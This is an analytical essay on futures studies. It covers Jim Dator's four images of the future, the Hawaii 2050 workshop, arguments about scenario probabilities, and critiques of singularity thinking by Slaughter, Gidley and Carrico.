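Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, sorted images of the future into four kinds, and most stories about superhuman machines belong to one of them. His classification is older and simpler than those in the surveys by Kuosa and by Kristóf and Nováky, which had no category for the singularity. In 1971 Hawaii's legislature set up the futures research centre that he directed, and in 1977 the university added a graduate programme (Hawai‘i Research Center for Futures Studies, 2006). Futurists call the approach that developed there the Manoa School.

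### Four piles of images

Early in his career, Dator believed that good data and scientific models would let him predict the one true future. Dator (2009) recalls in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* that he then met many forecasts that contradicted one another, although each made sense to anyone who accepted its premises. Some writers expected new technology to bring prosperity, while others expected overpopulation and exhausted resources. He concluded that nobody can accurately predict anything but the narrowest and nearest futures, and turned to studying images of the future, as Polak had.

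Dator collected images of the future from company and government plans, politicians' speeches, laws, science fiction, opinion polls, the last chapters of books, and his own students and audiences. He eventually sorted them into four groups.

- *Continued growth* is the official view of modern governments, schools and organisations, which exist largely to keep the economy growing. Dator found it by far the most common.
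- *Collapse* is a breakdown from any cause, such as war, a pandemic, a meteor or a failure of imagination. It ends in extinction or in a less developed society.
- *Discipline* is a future in which people judge growth to be undesirable or unsustainable, and organise their lives around fundamental values instead. The values may be ecological, religious or political.
- *Transformation* is a future in which technology, especially robotics and artificial intelligence, changes all life. Humanity takes a new "posthuman" form on an entirely artificial Earth, and intelligent life spreads into the solar system.

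The piles differ in their assumptions about how the world works, so high, medium and low forecasts of economic growth would all go in the first pile. Dator left out two kinds of image: the once-common belief that nothing much will change and the belief that the future is in God's hands.

Dator gives no counts and no rule for borderline cases, and says only that most images fell "very naturally" into one pile. Nobody else could retrace his sorting, so it does badly on the test of transparent method. In *The six scenario archetypes framework*, Fergnani and Song (2020) sorted 140 science fiction films set in the future and arrived at six types. Their sample was much narrower than Dator's, so they haven't refuted him, but a careful reader could evidently reach a number other than four.

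### Where the singularity falls

Dator's definition of transformation could almost be a summary of Kurzweil's singularity, and *The Singularity Is Near* is one of seven books he lists as basic sources for the category. But transformation includes more than the singularity. In a 1998 article quoted in the Institute for the Future's blog post *A Methodological Interlude*, Dator wrote that transformation usually comes in a "high tech" or a "high spirit" variety. His former student Candy (2010), in *The Futures of Everyday Life*, classifies the Book of Revelation as transformation along with Kurzweil. Futurists who classify the singularity this way are describing what kind of image of the future it is, without assessing the evidence for it.

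Dator separates forecasts about the same technologies by their outcome. Under collapse, he lists *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy expected much the same from robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as Kurzweil did, but feared that they could destroy humanity.

Other writers have classified Joy's essay differently. Candy lists it under transformation, apparently because of the technologies it describes. The philosopher Max More places Joy's remedy, giving up the most dangerous lines of research, among scenarios in which technology stands still. All three classifications are defensible because the essay describes a cause, a feared outcome and a recommended policy, and it can be classified by any of these.

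Good's intelligence explosion is equally hard to place because it could produce either a transformation or a collapse, depending on whether people can control the machines. Dator insists that none of the four futures is good or bad in itself, yet he defines transformation as a future that "anticipates and welcomes" posthuman life. That definition has no obvious place for someone who anticipates such a life and dreads it, so a researcher who looked for singularity thinking only under transformation would find mostly hopeful accounts.

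Kurzweil is also less typical of transformation than the reading list suggests. Candy observes that continued growth implies gradual change, while transformation implies a sudden shock. Kurzweil predicts a break in history, which fits transformation, but he does so by extending smooth curves, a method that fits continued growth.

### The workshop and Hawaii 2050

Dator uses the four futures mainly to help communities and organisations plan. The full process has seven steps. Participants first discuss (1) the history of their group, (2) its present problems, and (3) the trends and new issues that may affect it over the next 20 to 50 years. Next they (4) experience alternative futures, which Dator considers the most important step. They then (5) describe a future they would prefer, (6) decide what to do now to move towards it, and (7) set up a permanent unit to watch for change and repeat the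 exercise.

For the fourth step, the organisers divide people into groups of no more than ten and give each group one future. Nobody sees the other three until the end. The written instructions tell participants to suspend disbelief, to avoid arguing about whether the future will happen, and to make the best of it: "Love it, because you can't leave it." Each group answers five sets of questions:

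- What would people do in this future, which of today's problems would be gone, and what new ones would there be?
- How probable is it?
- How close is it to the future you would prefer?
- What five things should people do now to bring about its desirable parts?
- What five things should they do now to prevent the undesirable parts?

The organiser then reads each future aloud, and a reporter from the group presents its answers. Dator advises against facilitators because they tend to take over.

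The most elaborate version took place in August 2006, on the opening day of Hawaii 2050, a state project to write a sustainability plan. More than 500 residents came to a former pineapple cannery in Honolulu, where four rooms represented Hawaii in 2050 and actors from two improvisation companies played its inhabitants. Everyone visited two of the rooms without knowing what was inside. Each visit lasted half an hour according to Candy, who designed the event with his colleague Jake Dunagan, or 45 minutes according to Dator.

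In the continued growth room, two corporations running for governor debated in an underwater casino. In the collapse room, soldiers ruled Hawaii behind a puppet monarchy after a global economic meltdown, and visitors played refugees who had to swear loyalty. The discipline room was a compulsory class in subsistence skills, including making clothes from hemp. The transformation room was a clinic for improving the body. Its staff explained that unmodified humans were lowering the world's average happiness, and offered visitors gills, wings, a tail or photosynthetic skin.

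Candy calls the clinic a tongue-in-cheek version of the singularity, which he says is by definition nearly impossible to imagine. The designers solved this problem by showing altered bodies and leaving out the kind of intelligence that Vinge thought would make the future opaque, one that visitors couldn't follow. One customer had bought instant expertise in thousands of skills, but he could still chat about it. Any singularity scenario that people can discuss has to make a similar omission, so workshops of this kind can only explore versions of the singularity that are less opaque than Vinge's.

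Dator told the *Honolulu Advertiser* that the purpose was "to get you out of the present" (Hoover, 2006, *Taking a peek into Hawai'i's future*). In an exit survey, about 94 per cent of respondents agreed that the rooms were thought-provoking and motivated them to act. Candy admits that the question combined two different things. It also measured what people felt on the day, which is weak evidence that they later made different decisions.

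A telephone poll of 2,000 residents, conducted to help draft the plan, found no single preferred future, according to the *Star-Bulletin* (2007). The final *Hawai‘i 2050 Sustainability Plan* (2008) had five goals, which concerned the islands' way of life, economy, environment, social well-being and native Hawaiian culture. The clinic had no obvious influence on any of them. It may still have served its purpose, which was to loosen people's assumptions, but it isn't evidence that Hawaii was planning for a singularity.

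### A dated claim in the workshop

Suppose a teachers' union runs the exercise and gives one group a scenario based on the claim that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2045. In the scenario, machines do nearly all research and administration, every child has an excellent AI tutor, and most adults no longer need to earn a living.

The first questions are about daily life. The teachers might answer that they would spend their days looking after children and settling quarrels, since the machines would explain algebra better. Staff shortages would be gone, but the teachers might worry about who controls the tutors and why a teenager should study at all. The group can reach these useful answers without believing in the date.

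The question about probability is harder because the scenario contains more than the original claim. Suppose the group thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2045 and, if it comes, a 25 per cent chance that life will look roughly like the scenario. The whole scenario then has a 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent, chance. Two participants who say "10 per cent" and "40 per cent" may agree completely but be answering different questions. Vivid details make this confusion more likely because each one makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable.

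The group may like the tutors but dislike depending on whoever owns them. Its five actions in favour of this future might include testing artificial tutors in a few schools and training teachers for pastoral work. Its five precautions might include public control of pupils' data and a right to be taught by a person. Most of these would be sensible whether superintelligence arrived in 2060 or never arrived and ordinary software kept improving.

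The exercise therefore shows how people would respond to the claim but doesn't test whether it is true. None of the questions covers how anyone arrived at 2045 or what would show that the date was wrong. The date could still affect the answers, because a union that expected the change in five years would have no time for a slow trial, but the workshop gives participants no way to choose between that date and 2045.

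The claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2045 could fit more than one of Dator's four futures. If superintelligence escaped human control, the result would be collapse. If strict rules allowed people to use it only for medicine, the result would be closer to discipline. Evidence that it is coming would make continued growth as people know it less likely, but would not by itself show which of the other three futures to expect.

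### Equal attention and equal probability

Dator writes that none of the four futures is the "most likely scenario" and that all have "equal probabilities of happening" in the long run. He concludes that people need to consider them "in equal measure and sincerity". But whether the futures are equally probable and whether they deserve equal attention are separate questions, and neither answer depends on the other.

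Giving each future the same time is a good rule for a workshop. Dator found that most people expect whatever is happening now to continue, and that clients usually refused to discuss collapse. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planning from a single scenario makes anchoring more likely, where the first estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all later ones. Equal time is a simple defence against this. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, describes a similar argument, that managers should consider all their scenarios equally likely and prepare for each. But a community can prepare for four futures without considering them equally likely, just as a household can buy fire insurance without thinking that a fire is as likely as no fire.

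The claim about probability is much weaker. Dator offers no evidence for it, and it can't come from counting images, since he says continued growth is far more common than the rest. He could appeal to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one, but the result then depends on how one divides the possibilities. Transformation gets 25 per cent in a scheme of four, while each type in Fergnani and Song's scheme of six would get about 17 per cent. Dator has also run a workshop on space exploration with five futures, two of them versions of continued growth. Growth would have a probability of 40 per cent if he weighted the five scenarios equally, and 25 per cent if he weighted the four kinds equally.

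The phrase "in the long run" is also a problem because Dator doesn't say when. Probabilities that add up to 100 per cent need outcomes that exclude one another at a stated time. Over a long enough period, all four futures could happen in turn, as an economy might grow for fifty years, collapse, recover under strict discipline and finally give way to something posthuman.

Equal probabilities also can't survive evidence that favours one future. Suppose that someone gives each of the four a 25 per cent chance of describing the world in 2060. She then learns something that is three times as likely in a world heading for transformation as in any of the other three, perhaps that machines have begun to design better machines with little human help. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to one:

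0.25 × 3 / (0.25 × 3 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5

Transformation rises to 50 per cent, and the other three fall to about 17 per cent each. She could keep all four at 25 per cent only if every observation were equally likely in all four futures. But then the third step of Dator's own process, in which participants study trends and emerging issues, would have little point.

Dator's other work suggests that he doesn't hold the probabilities equal either. In the same year he published *The Unholy Trinity, Plus One* (2009), based on talks he had been giving around Honolulu about dangers to Hawaii's economy and environment. *"New beginnings" within a new normal for the four futures* (Dator, 2014) announced the end of an era that had rested on cheap energy, a benign environment, effective government and continued economic growth. Dator thought it far too late to prevent the change, and asked futurists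 to build this "new normal" into all four futures. A continued growth future is at a serious disadvantage if it has to start after continued growth has ended. Dator could reply that growth may resume, since he also allows for "renewed" growth. That would justify keeping the category, but it's hardly a reason to think continued growth exactly as probable as collapse.

The workshop makes more sense if equal weighting is only a teaching device. Participants have to say how probable their future is, and if Dator's claim were literally true, the right answer would always be 25 per cent. Candy explains that the method deals with perceptions of likelihood rather than scientific estimates. Dator had made a more modest claim in the 1998 article. He tried not to favour any of the four futures and thought terms such as "most likely" were irrelevant to the exercise, though he admitted he had his own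 vision of a transformational society. This version is easier to defend because a teacher can have a favourite and still give the others a fair hearing.

Some of Dator's colleagues have dropped the assumption that the four futures are equally probable. The Institute for Alternative Futures, which he co-founded, starts with a "most likely" future that usually resembles continued growth, then adds a scenario about what could go wrong and one or two visionary ones (Bezold, 2009, *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures*). Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, questions the widespread use of probability for thinking about the future. If he is right, futurists should abandon Dator's four equal probabilities as well as other people's percentages.

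The four futures don't always deserve equal attention. The time each deserves depends on its probability, how much is at stake, and what preparation could change. Governments already devote most of their planning to continued growth, so an extra hour on any of the other three may be more useful. This is a good reason to discuss a singularity even with people who think it improbable. But the singularity's place among the four isn't evidence that it has a one in four chance of happening.

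### Two other sets of scenarios

In *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009), the transhumanist Max More complained that Kurzweil's success had reduced discussion of the future to arguments for and against one scenario, the singularity. He proposed ten scenarios, which combine five rates of technological change with two ways of bringing it about. Change is *voluntarist* when it emerges from many separate decisions and *authoritarian* when a central power directs it.

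At the lowest rate of technological progress, civilisation abandons technology, either by choice or after a world war or the rise of a global theocracy. At the second, technology stands still. At the third, which More also calls the "Boring Future", it advances at a steady, linear pace. At the fourth, the *Surge*, progress is exponential much of the time but suffers setbacks and slowdowns. At the fifth, the singularity, superintelligence arrives abruptly or progress grows faster than exponentially.

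The top two rates are easy to confuse. If a capability doubles every ten years, it grows 32-fold in fifty years. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next nine, and so on down to four, it grows 128-fold in forty-nine years and is still speeding up. In More's view, slow adoption, organisational inertia, regulation, public opposition or a failure to build superintelligent AI might keep the doubling time constant. His example was nuclear power in the United States, where the technology worked but other things held it back.

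Dator would probably not count all of these as alternative futures, because they mostly differ in the amount of one variable. However, More's scale has an advantage for judging the singularity, because someone who expects rapid progress in AI but no intelligence explosion can choose the Surge, whereas in Dator's scheme she has to choose between growth and transformation. More also says which scenarios he finds implausible. He doubts that everyone would voluntarily stop developing new technology, and finds a halt by force somewhat more believable.

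The other comparison is *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, which the risk researcher Seth Baum and colleagues published in the journal *foresight* in 2019. They describe four types of trajectory over the whole period in which human civilisation could exist. In a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events greatly harm it. A *technological transformation* puts it on a fundamentally different course, and in an *astronomical* trajectory it expands beyond Earth.

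The table applies the three sets of definitions to four ways in which AI might develop.

| What happens | Dator | More | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines remake human life for the better | Transformation | Singularity | Technological transformation |
| Superintelligent machines cause human extinction | Collapse | Singularity | Catastrophe |
| Governments permanently ban advanced AI | Discipline | Stationary, at least in part | Status quo, for as long as it lasts |
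| AI improves quickly but never sets off an explosion | Continued growth or transformation | Surge | Depends on how much society changes |

The hopeful and the disastrous singularity involve the same rate of change, so More keeps them together. Dator and Baum's group separate them by outcome. This is more useful to someone deciding what to prevent, but it makes it harder to see that both begin with the same machines. Baum and colleagues also have no equivalent of Dator's discipline future. They might class a society that deliberately gave up growth for its values as a status quo trajectory, even though its people would have changed nearly everything they cared about.

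Baum and colleagues judge some trajectories less likely than others. They think the status quo probably can't last into the distant future, partly because slow astronomical processes, such as the ageing of the Sun, will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. They regard several versions of the other three trajectories as possible. Their judgement is compatible with a forecast that life in fifty years will be much like life today, because the status quo can be the most probable future for 2075 and still be almost impossible a billion years later.

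## The singularity as pop futurism and technotopia in Slaughter and Gidley

Dator asked workshop groups to take every image of the future seriously, but two other prominent futurists, Richard Slaughter and Jennifer Gidley, rank images like the singularity near the bottom. Both have been president of the World Futures Studies Federation, so their criticism comes from the centre of the field. Their objections are partly about values and power and partly about what machines can do, and progress in AI can settle only those about machines.

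### Slaughter's levels of futures work

In *Critical Futures Study and Worldview Design*, a 1991 essay, Slaughter compares a society to a building whose foundations nobody sees. One of his examples is a school principal who reluctantly bought a new refrigerator because a single part had failed and he couldn't find a replacement. On the surface, the problem was a broken part. Beneath it was an industry that plans for its products to become obsolete, and beneath that was a belief that people are separate from nature and may use it as they like. Slaughter thinks a great many problems can't be solved at the level where people first notice them.

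He therefore sorted futures work into four levels of depth. *Pop futurism*, the lowest level, takes existing society as given and assumes that science and technology will create the future. His example was Toffler's famous *Future Shock*. *Problem-focused* work, such as *The Limits to Growth* (1972), looks for solutions but leaves most assumptions alone. *Critical* work compares the assumptions of different cultures and traditions of enquiry. *Epistemological* work looks for the source of problems in a culture's worldview and in what it counts as knowledge.

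In *Beyond the Mundane* (2002), Slaughter merged the two deepest levels and asked six questions about the three that remained. The table summarizes his answers.

| Question | Pop futurism | Problem-oriented work | Critical and epistemological work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same? | Seldom asks | Existing institutions, rules and social relations | Nothing, since people can question any structure |
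| What are the key trends? | Obvious outward trends, especially in technology | Social and economic trends, and the laws that respond to them | The values and metaphors on which those trends depend |
| How does change happen? | Snapshots without history | Through complex social processes, studied area by area | Through contests over interests, power and culture |
| What are the problems? | Shocking or familiar ones, or hardly any | The main subject, with detailed analysis and possible solutions | Whatever some group has defined as a problem, which others could define differently |
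| What is in the pipeline? | Mainly new gadgets | Developments that scanning can detect | Far more choices than anyone has seriously explored |
| Where does hope come from? | Wealth, power and technical progress | Well-grounded reforms and new institutions | Renewed worldviews and new stages of civilised life |

Given the claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2045, a pop futurist would describe the machines and the wonderful or terrible things they will do. Someone working at the second level would ask which safety tests, labour laws and taxes a government should prepare. A critical futurist would ask who decided that the world needs more intelligence, and who gains when the public believes the prediction.

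The levels depend on how people work rather than on their subject. Slaughter's second example of pop futurism in the 2002 paper is a Queensland government plan for the state's schools in 2010, which he found dull and bureaucratic. He thought it had the same faults as more exciting pop futurism: no attention to underlying assumptions, no critique, treatment of everything as a means to an end, and a thin view of the future.

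### Whether the singularity belongs at the lowest level

The word "singularity" does not appear in *Beyond the Mundane*, but Slaughter names Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as pop futurism. Placing the singularity at this lowest level is therefore an inference from what he wrote about Kurzweil. The inference is safe for Kurzweil's later books, which develop the same argument, but less safe for other writers.

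Slaughter was astonished that anyone could contemplate scanning human minds into computers without asking whether people need or want this, and he disliked the book's air of inevitability. He thought Kurzweil knew a great deal about computers but much less about people, societies and ecosystems. He also borrowed the philosopher John Searle's distinction between syntax, a set of rules for handling symbols, and semantics, what the symbols mean. The computer that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess followed rules very fast, and Slaughter considered it a category error to find meaning in that.

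Slaughter's complaint about need and desirability is fair, and would be even if every date in the book were right. His argument from Searle is weaker than he wants, because the computer still won. If a machine can beat the world champion without understanding chess, it might also design a better computer chip without understanding chips, which is all an intelligence explosion requires. The argument is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's hope of moving a human mind into a machine, since surviving as a copy that understands nothing would be worth little.

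Kurzweil's book doesn't fit the description of pop futurism perfectly either. Slaughter calls this kind of work largely bereft of theory, but Kurzweil does have a theory of accelerating change, though it may be wrong and he may hold it uncritically. Good and Vinge are even harder to classify. Good's argument is an explicit chain of premises, and Vinge described what people would see if he was mistaken. But neither examined the worldview behind his ideas in the way Slaughter wants, so they meet only some of Slaughter's criteria.

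A work's subject has little effect on its level in Slaughter's scheme, as one of his examples of problem-oriented work shows. In 1997 Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden published "The Long Boom" in *Wired*. In their scenario, five waves of technology raise world economic growth to 6 per cent a year, doubling the economy in about twelve years, and a later generation may meet "a new species of their own making". Slaughter criticises the scenario sharply for its free-market ideology and for treating non-Western cultures as obstacles. Yet he discusses it at the second level, above the Queensland school plan, so including a posthuman species does not seem to confine a work to the lowest level.

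Slaughter had a practical reason for wanting a ranking. He thought pop futurism held back the field's acceptance by producing caricatures. Riedy (2021) writes in *The critical futurist* that Slaughter has consistently argued that futures studies needs a strong disciplinary basis if decision-makers and the public are to take it seriously. If so, separating the field from Kurzweil's kind of writing helps its reputation whether or not Kurzweil is right.

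Riedy's story shows why the levels are useful. As a doctoral student he was building an engineering model to show that Australia could run on renewable energy, and he began to doubt that proving it feasible would make it happen. *Beyond the Mundane* was one of the first papers to address this doubt, and he moved from engineering towards the social sciences. Politics can block a feasible future, but the engineering question still mattered because political support can't make an impossible future happen. The same is true of superintelligence, so critical work can add to the technical question without replacing it.

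"Deeper" work asks more searching questions, but the ranking also needs a way to tell correct deep answers from incorrect ones, and Slaughter doesn't explain how to do this. Virmajoki's question about how analysts check the myths they find applies here too.

### From pop futurism to technoscience

Over the next twenty years, Slaughter went from criticising a kind of book to criticising a whole way of developing technology. Slaughter (2008), in *Is America “the land of the future”?*, argued that the United States was sponsoring an exploitative and unsustainable model of development, and that American futurists in particular should reconsider their roles. *Starting points and emerging issues*, a chapter of his book *Deleting Dystopia*, begins from two assumptions. One is that technology is "not merely stuff", because every device comes out of long social and economic processes that its users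 can't see. The other is that new technologies are ambiguous. Companies advertise the benefits, and the drawbacks appear later, as when people who rely on satellite navigation become worse at finding their own way.

Slaughter (2024), in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, applied this to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in late 2022. *Technoscience* is his name for science that is no longer independent of usefulness and the market. Drawing on the writer Richard King, he writes that it ignores the social and political conditions of innovation, denies how far technologies shape human affairs, and encourages people to think of themselves as complicated machines. He adds that it divides the world into software and hardware. Kurzweil's plan to transfer minds between bodies depends on that division, but Good's argument does not.

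The dilemma in the paper's title comes from the belief that further waves of high technology will improve human life. Slaughter replies that every gain in power also helps criminals and hostile states. His examples include fake pornography made from images of real women and hacking tools built on language models. He describes a sequence in which a technology enables people, then makes them dependent, then leaves them vulnerable and finally threatens them. He proposes public assessment of new technologies by permanent institutions like the Office of Technology Assessment, which the United States abolished. He doesn't reject AI altogether, and describes three projects favourably, including one that tries to use AI to strengthen democracy.

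The paper does not name the singularity, but parts of it would apply to anyone who hopes for one. Slaughter came closer in a 2025 webinar for the Association of Professional Futurists. Balzer reports in *Re-assessing the IT Revolution in the Age of AI* that Slaughter called the beliefs of Silicon Valley's elite a sort of "technological salvationism". Its believers expect this world to end soon and a perfect one to begin, through transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human biological limits), virtual utopias or the colonisation of space. Slaughter objected that this offers nothing to the billions of people who will have to live in the world as it is.

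That objection is about who benefits, so it would stand even if the machines improved. Slaughter separately objects to the term "artificial intelligence", and his position has shifted. In the 2024 paper he wrote that intelligence has no machine equivalent and proposed the term "machine learning". In Balzer's report of the webinar he prefers "machine intelligence", which suggests that machines have some intelligence after all.

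### Gidley's two futures

Gidley, a psychologist and educator, divided futures more simply in a 2017 article for Paradigm Explorer, the journal of the Scientific and Medical Network. The article draws on her book of the same year, *The Future: A Very Short Introduction*. *Human-centred futures* rest on the view that people are kind, fair, capable of consciously developing themselves, and responsible for keeping humanity and the Earth in balance. In *technotopian futures*, people expect technology to perfect or replace the human being. She admits that she is deliberately oversimplifying.

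Gidley bases the division on *Changing Images of Man* (1982), in which Oliver Markley and Willis Harman contrasted an "evolutionary transformational" image of human development with a "technological extrapolationist" one. Their labels are fairly neutral, but Gidley defines human-centred futures by their ideals and technotopian futures by their faults, calling the latter dehumanising, scientistic and atomistic. Dator could place the same images under transformation without condemning them. Gidley's scheme has no obvious place for someone who wants both better schools and brain implants. It also excludes, by definition, the possibility that a technotopian future might be humane.

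Gidley places the singularity on the technotopian side, describing it as the eventual convergence of human and machine and as another term for posthumanism. This description fits Kurzweil's version, but Good's doesn't involve machines merging with people, and Vinge saw linking people and computers as only one of four routes to the singularity. Her criticisms of merging with machines therefore don't apply to much of singularity thinking.

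Gidley makes three main charges. The first is technological determinism, the belief that a society's technology drives its development and values. The second is ignorance of history. She traces thought about the future back three thousand years and finds that most transhumanist writers seem unaware of this history, in which hopes of technological plenty have alternated with fears of scarcity. They credit the biologist Julian Huxley with the word "transhumanism", but his 1957 description of "man remaining man, but transcending himself" was closer to spiritual growth than to engineering. The third charge is that technotopians have a limited idea of intelligence.

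Gidley exempts the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, by name from the charge of historical ignorance. She also notes that his transhumanism doesn't require optimism, since he regularly warns that advanced technology could cause human extinction. She does not exempt him from the charge about intelligence, because she says Oxford philosophers, like Google engineers, seem unaware of forms of reasoning higher than their own. Slaughter, in *Questioning the Primacy of Technoscience*, counts Bostrom among the "high-tech boosters" of general AI. Gidley's reading is better, because Bostrom is best known for a book about how superintelligence might go wrong.

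The charge that technotopians are ignorant of history is a reason to read them carefully, but people who know no history can still extrapolate a trend correctly. To use the charge as evidence against their forecasts, a critic would have to show that some past episode resembles the present one closely enough to predict how it will end. Gidley's account of alternating waves of hope and fear is a start, though it describes moods and covers little of what engineers achieved during each wave.

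Gidley also holds the evidence for her own view to a lower standard. She cites three bodies of research to show that people can develop extraordinary abilities without machines. One is an archive of 10,000 studies in which Michael Murphy, a founder of the Esalen Institute, documents "supernormal" experiences among mystics, martial artists and athletes. Some of these achievements are real and measurable. But Gidley also accepts the reports of mystics as evidence for where humanity is heading, which weakens her case for dismissing a forecast based on the measured performance of computers as fantasy.

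Slaughter and Gidley support each other. Slaughter's 2024 paper cites Gidley's book for the view that AI may be a category error, and a review on the website of Foresight International, Slaughter's organisation, endorses her attack on the idea that humans could merge with machines. This shows that the position has a following among critical futurists, but it doesn't amount to two independent findings about machines.

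### Carrico's superlative futurology

Carrico (2013), a harsher critic from outside the field, distinguishes mainstream futurology, which includes think-tank reports and corporate scenarios, from *superlative* futurism in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*. He argues that superlative futurists inflate ordinary public concerns into promises of escape from the human condition. Concern about secure networks and usable software becomes a project to create superintelligence, medical research becomes a quest for superhuman bodies and near-immortality, and the relief of poverty becomes superabundance for all. Carrico compares these goals to the attributes of God, and other critics also draw comparisons with religion.

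His best argument is that there are only particular technologies, not technology in general. At any time, some are speeding up while others slow down, stall or disappear, so it makes no sense to say that technology as a whole is accelerating. Kurzweil could answer that he measures particular things, such as the number of calculations a dollar will buy. But he would then have to explain why progress in those things should speed up everything else, since a faster chip does not by itself speed up a clinical trial or a planning inquiry.

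Carrico also calls Moore's law a "destiny engine", because futurists use it to dismiss every question about whether AI is coherent or desirable. He thought the law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of sand. He was right that chips alone are not enough, since later progress also depended on new methods and huge quantities of data. But the comparison with sand was a bad one, because cheap computation was one of the main things that made those methods work.

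Futurists can't easily use this critique, because Carrico is just as critical of them. He calls scenarios an impoverished kind of science fiction without plot or characters, and says that offering four alternative futures instead of one is hardly an improvement. His criticism would apply to Dator and most foresight consultants as well as to Kurzweil.

Carrico's criticism might also apply to Gidley. He calls the opposite of superlative futurism *supernative* futurism, whose adherents defend an idealised human nature against technology. He thinks both camps exaggerate what technology can do and let a small group decide what a proper human being is. Gidley does not want human nature to stay fixed, but she calls technological enhancement "anti-human" and expects it to halt the natural evolution of higher faculties. Carrico would ask of this natural evolution, as he would of any implant, who benefits,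 what is lost and whose values are used to judge it.

### The charge of technological determinism

Technological determinism can mean that technology shapes society, as cars shaped suburbs, or that technology develops by its own logic and people cannot steer it. Slaughter accepts a version of the first claim, since he complains that engineers deny how far technologies shape human life, but he rejects the second. The charge of determinism against singularity writers has to be mainly about the second claim, or it would apply to their critics as well.

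Kurzweil comes closest to deserving the determinist label, because his dates require the curves to continue through wars, recessions and changes of government. Vinge relied on competition, which is a social cause, and Good left open whether people would inevitably build the first machine. Determinism also does not imply optimism. *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature* points out that people can be hopeful or gloomy whether they see technology as an autonomous force or as a matter of human choice.

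Even against Kurzweil, the charge doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. A statistician can predict roughly how many couples in a country will marry next year, although every couple is free not to. Progress in chips could likewise follow a regular curve because thousands of engineers and investors keep making similar choices. The forecast fails only if enough of them choose differently, so a critic needs evidence that they will do so, not merely that they could.

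Slaughter's own account offers little such evidence. In the 2024 paper he writes that a public call for a moratorium on large AI experiments did nothing to slow research or investment, and that the US government repeatedly failed to control the industry. A determinist could cite both points as support. Slaughter answers that the failure had political causes, above all a forty-year preference for small government and free markets, and that politics can therefore undo it. He is probably right that it could, but his book's favourite example of a society that did so is fictional. The Kesh, who keep advanced machines at the edge of their lives and put ritual at the centre, come from a novel by Ursula Le Guin.

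### What the critics said machines could not do

In her Paradigm Explorer article, Gidley called machine superintelligence "a science fiction concept". Relying on Bostrom's history of earlier cycles since the 1950s, she suggested that enthusiasm for the singularity might soon give way to a fifth "AI winter", a period of disappointment after high hopes. That winter did not come, and five years later ChatGPT set off a surge of investment. By late 2026, AI systems could finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations.

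No publicly known machine yet meets the strict definition of superintelligence, but calling the concept science fiction suggests that it is too remote to plan for, which is no longer a reasonable view. Gidley also claims that machine capability will always be limited by the design and programming of its inventors. If this means that machines can't go beyond what their inventors know, it has held up even worse than the science fiction label, because a system that proves a theorem its designers could not prove has gone beyond what they knew.

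Gidley also argued that even a successful general AI would stop at what the psychologist Jean Piaget called *formal operations*, the ability to reason systematically about abstract possibilities. Piaget considered this the final stage of a child's mental growth, but later psychologists described *postformal* reasoning in mature adults, who can handle paradox, see several viewpoints and reflect on themselves. Gidley held that AI would not reach this stage because programmers write in binary logic. But a system isn't limited to the logic of its parts. Nerve cells either fire or don't, yet people can think in more than yes-or-no terms. Modern language models run on binary hardware, but they learn from human writing that includes plenty of paradox and self-reflection. Psychologists would need a good test to tell whether these models reason postformally or only imitate it.

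Whether "artificial intelligence" is an oxymoron depends on what one means by intelligence, and Gidley has a point that researchers often fail to say. The word "artificial" doesn't settle the question, since artificial light is light but artificial flowers are not flowers. Good's argument doesn't require calling machines intelligent, because the feedback loop can still start if a machine can design more capable machines.

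Slaughter wrote in 2024 that machines will never be conscious. Nothing AI has achieved since refutes him, because good performance doesn't prove that a machine has experiences. His claim matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as software, but it has almost no bearing on whether machines will transform the economy or escape control. Slaughter himself thought the long-term risks of AI were quite possibly existential, which is consistent with his claim because a machine can do harm without feeling anything.

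At the end of the same paper, he describes a television documentary in which ChatGPT wrote a comedy routine and the audience sat in silence. One bad routine from a 2023 system is weak evidence of what later systems can do, and a case for human agency shouldn't depend on AI remaining bad at comedy.

Much of what Gidley says would still hold if superintelligence arrived next year. She quotes the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's remark that every extension of man is an amputation, and fears that people who let machines think for them will lose the ability to think for themselves. More capable machines make that more likely. Her proposal to spend more on developing people and less on replacing them is a judgement about priorities, as is the related objection about well-being that Richard Eckersley raised in a 2006 debate. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*,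 similarly complains that Kurzweil neglects the ethical and social dilemmas of the changes he celebrates in his latest book.

### Where a forecast comes from and what it does

Slaughter, Gidley and Carrico argue that the idea of the singularity grew out of Silicon Valley's worldview and serves its interests. Even if they are right, a defender can reply that this doesn't make the forecast false. An umbrella company has an interest in forecasting rain, but its forecast may still be correct. A forecaster's interest is a good reason to check the forecast against another source, but only what actually happens can refute it.

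The critics can answer that the comparison is misleading, because a forecast about technology can affect what people build, whereas an umbrella company can't make it rain. Grba (2025) observes that speculation about general AI, superintelligence and the singularity influences computer science research and drives practice in the AI industry. For example, an investor who expects superintelligence may pay for bigger computers, and an engineer who expects it may join the company building them.

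This answer is strong, but it works against the claim that the forecast is fantasy. If superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 when investors ignore the idea, and a 35 per cent chance when they believe in it, then a forecaster who announces 35 per cent and persuades everyone will have given the correct figure, partly because she announced it. The more power the critics attribute to such forecasts, the more seriously they should take the possibility that the forecasts come true. But belief can attract funding for research without guaranteeing that the research succeeds, as the AI winters showed.

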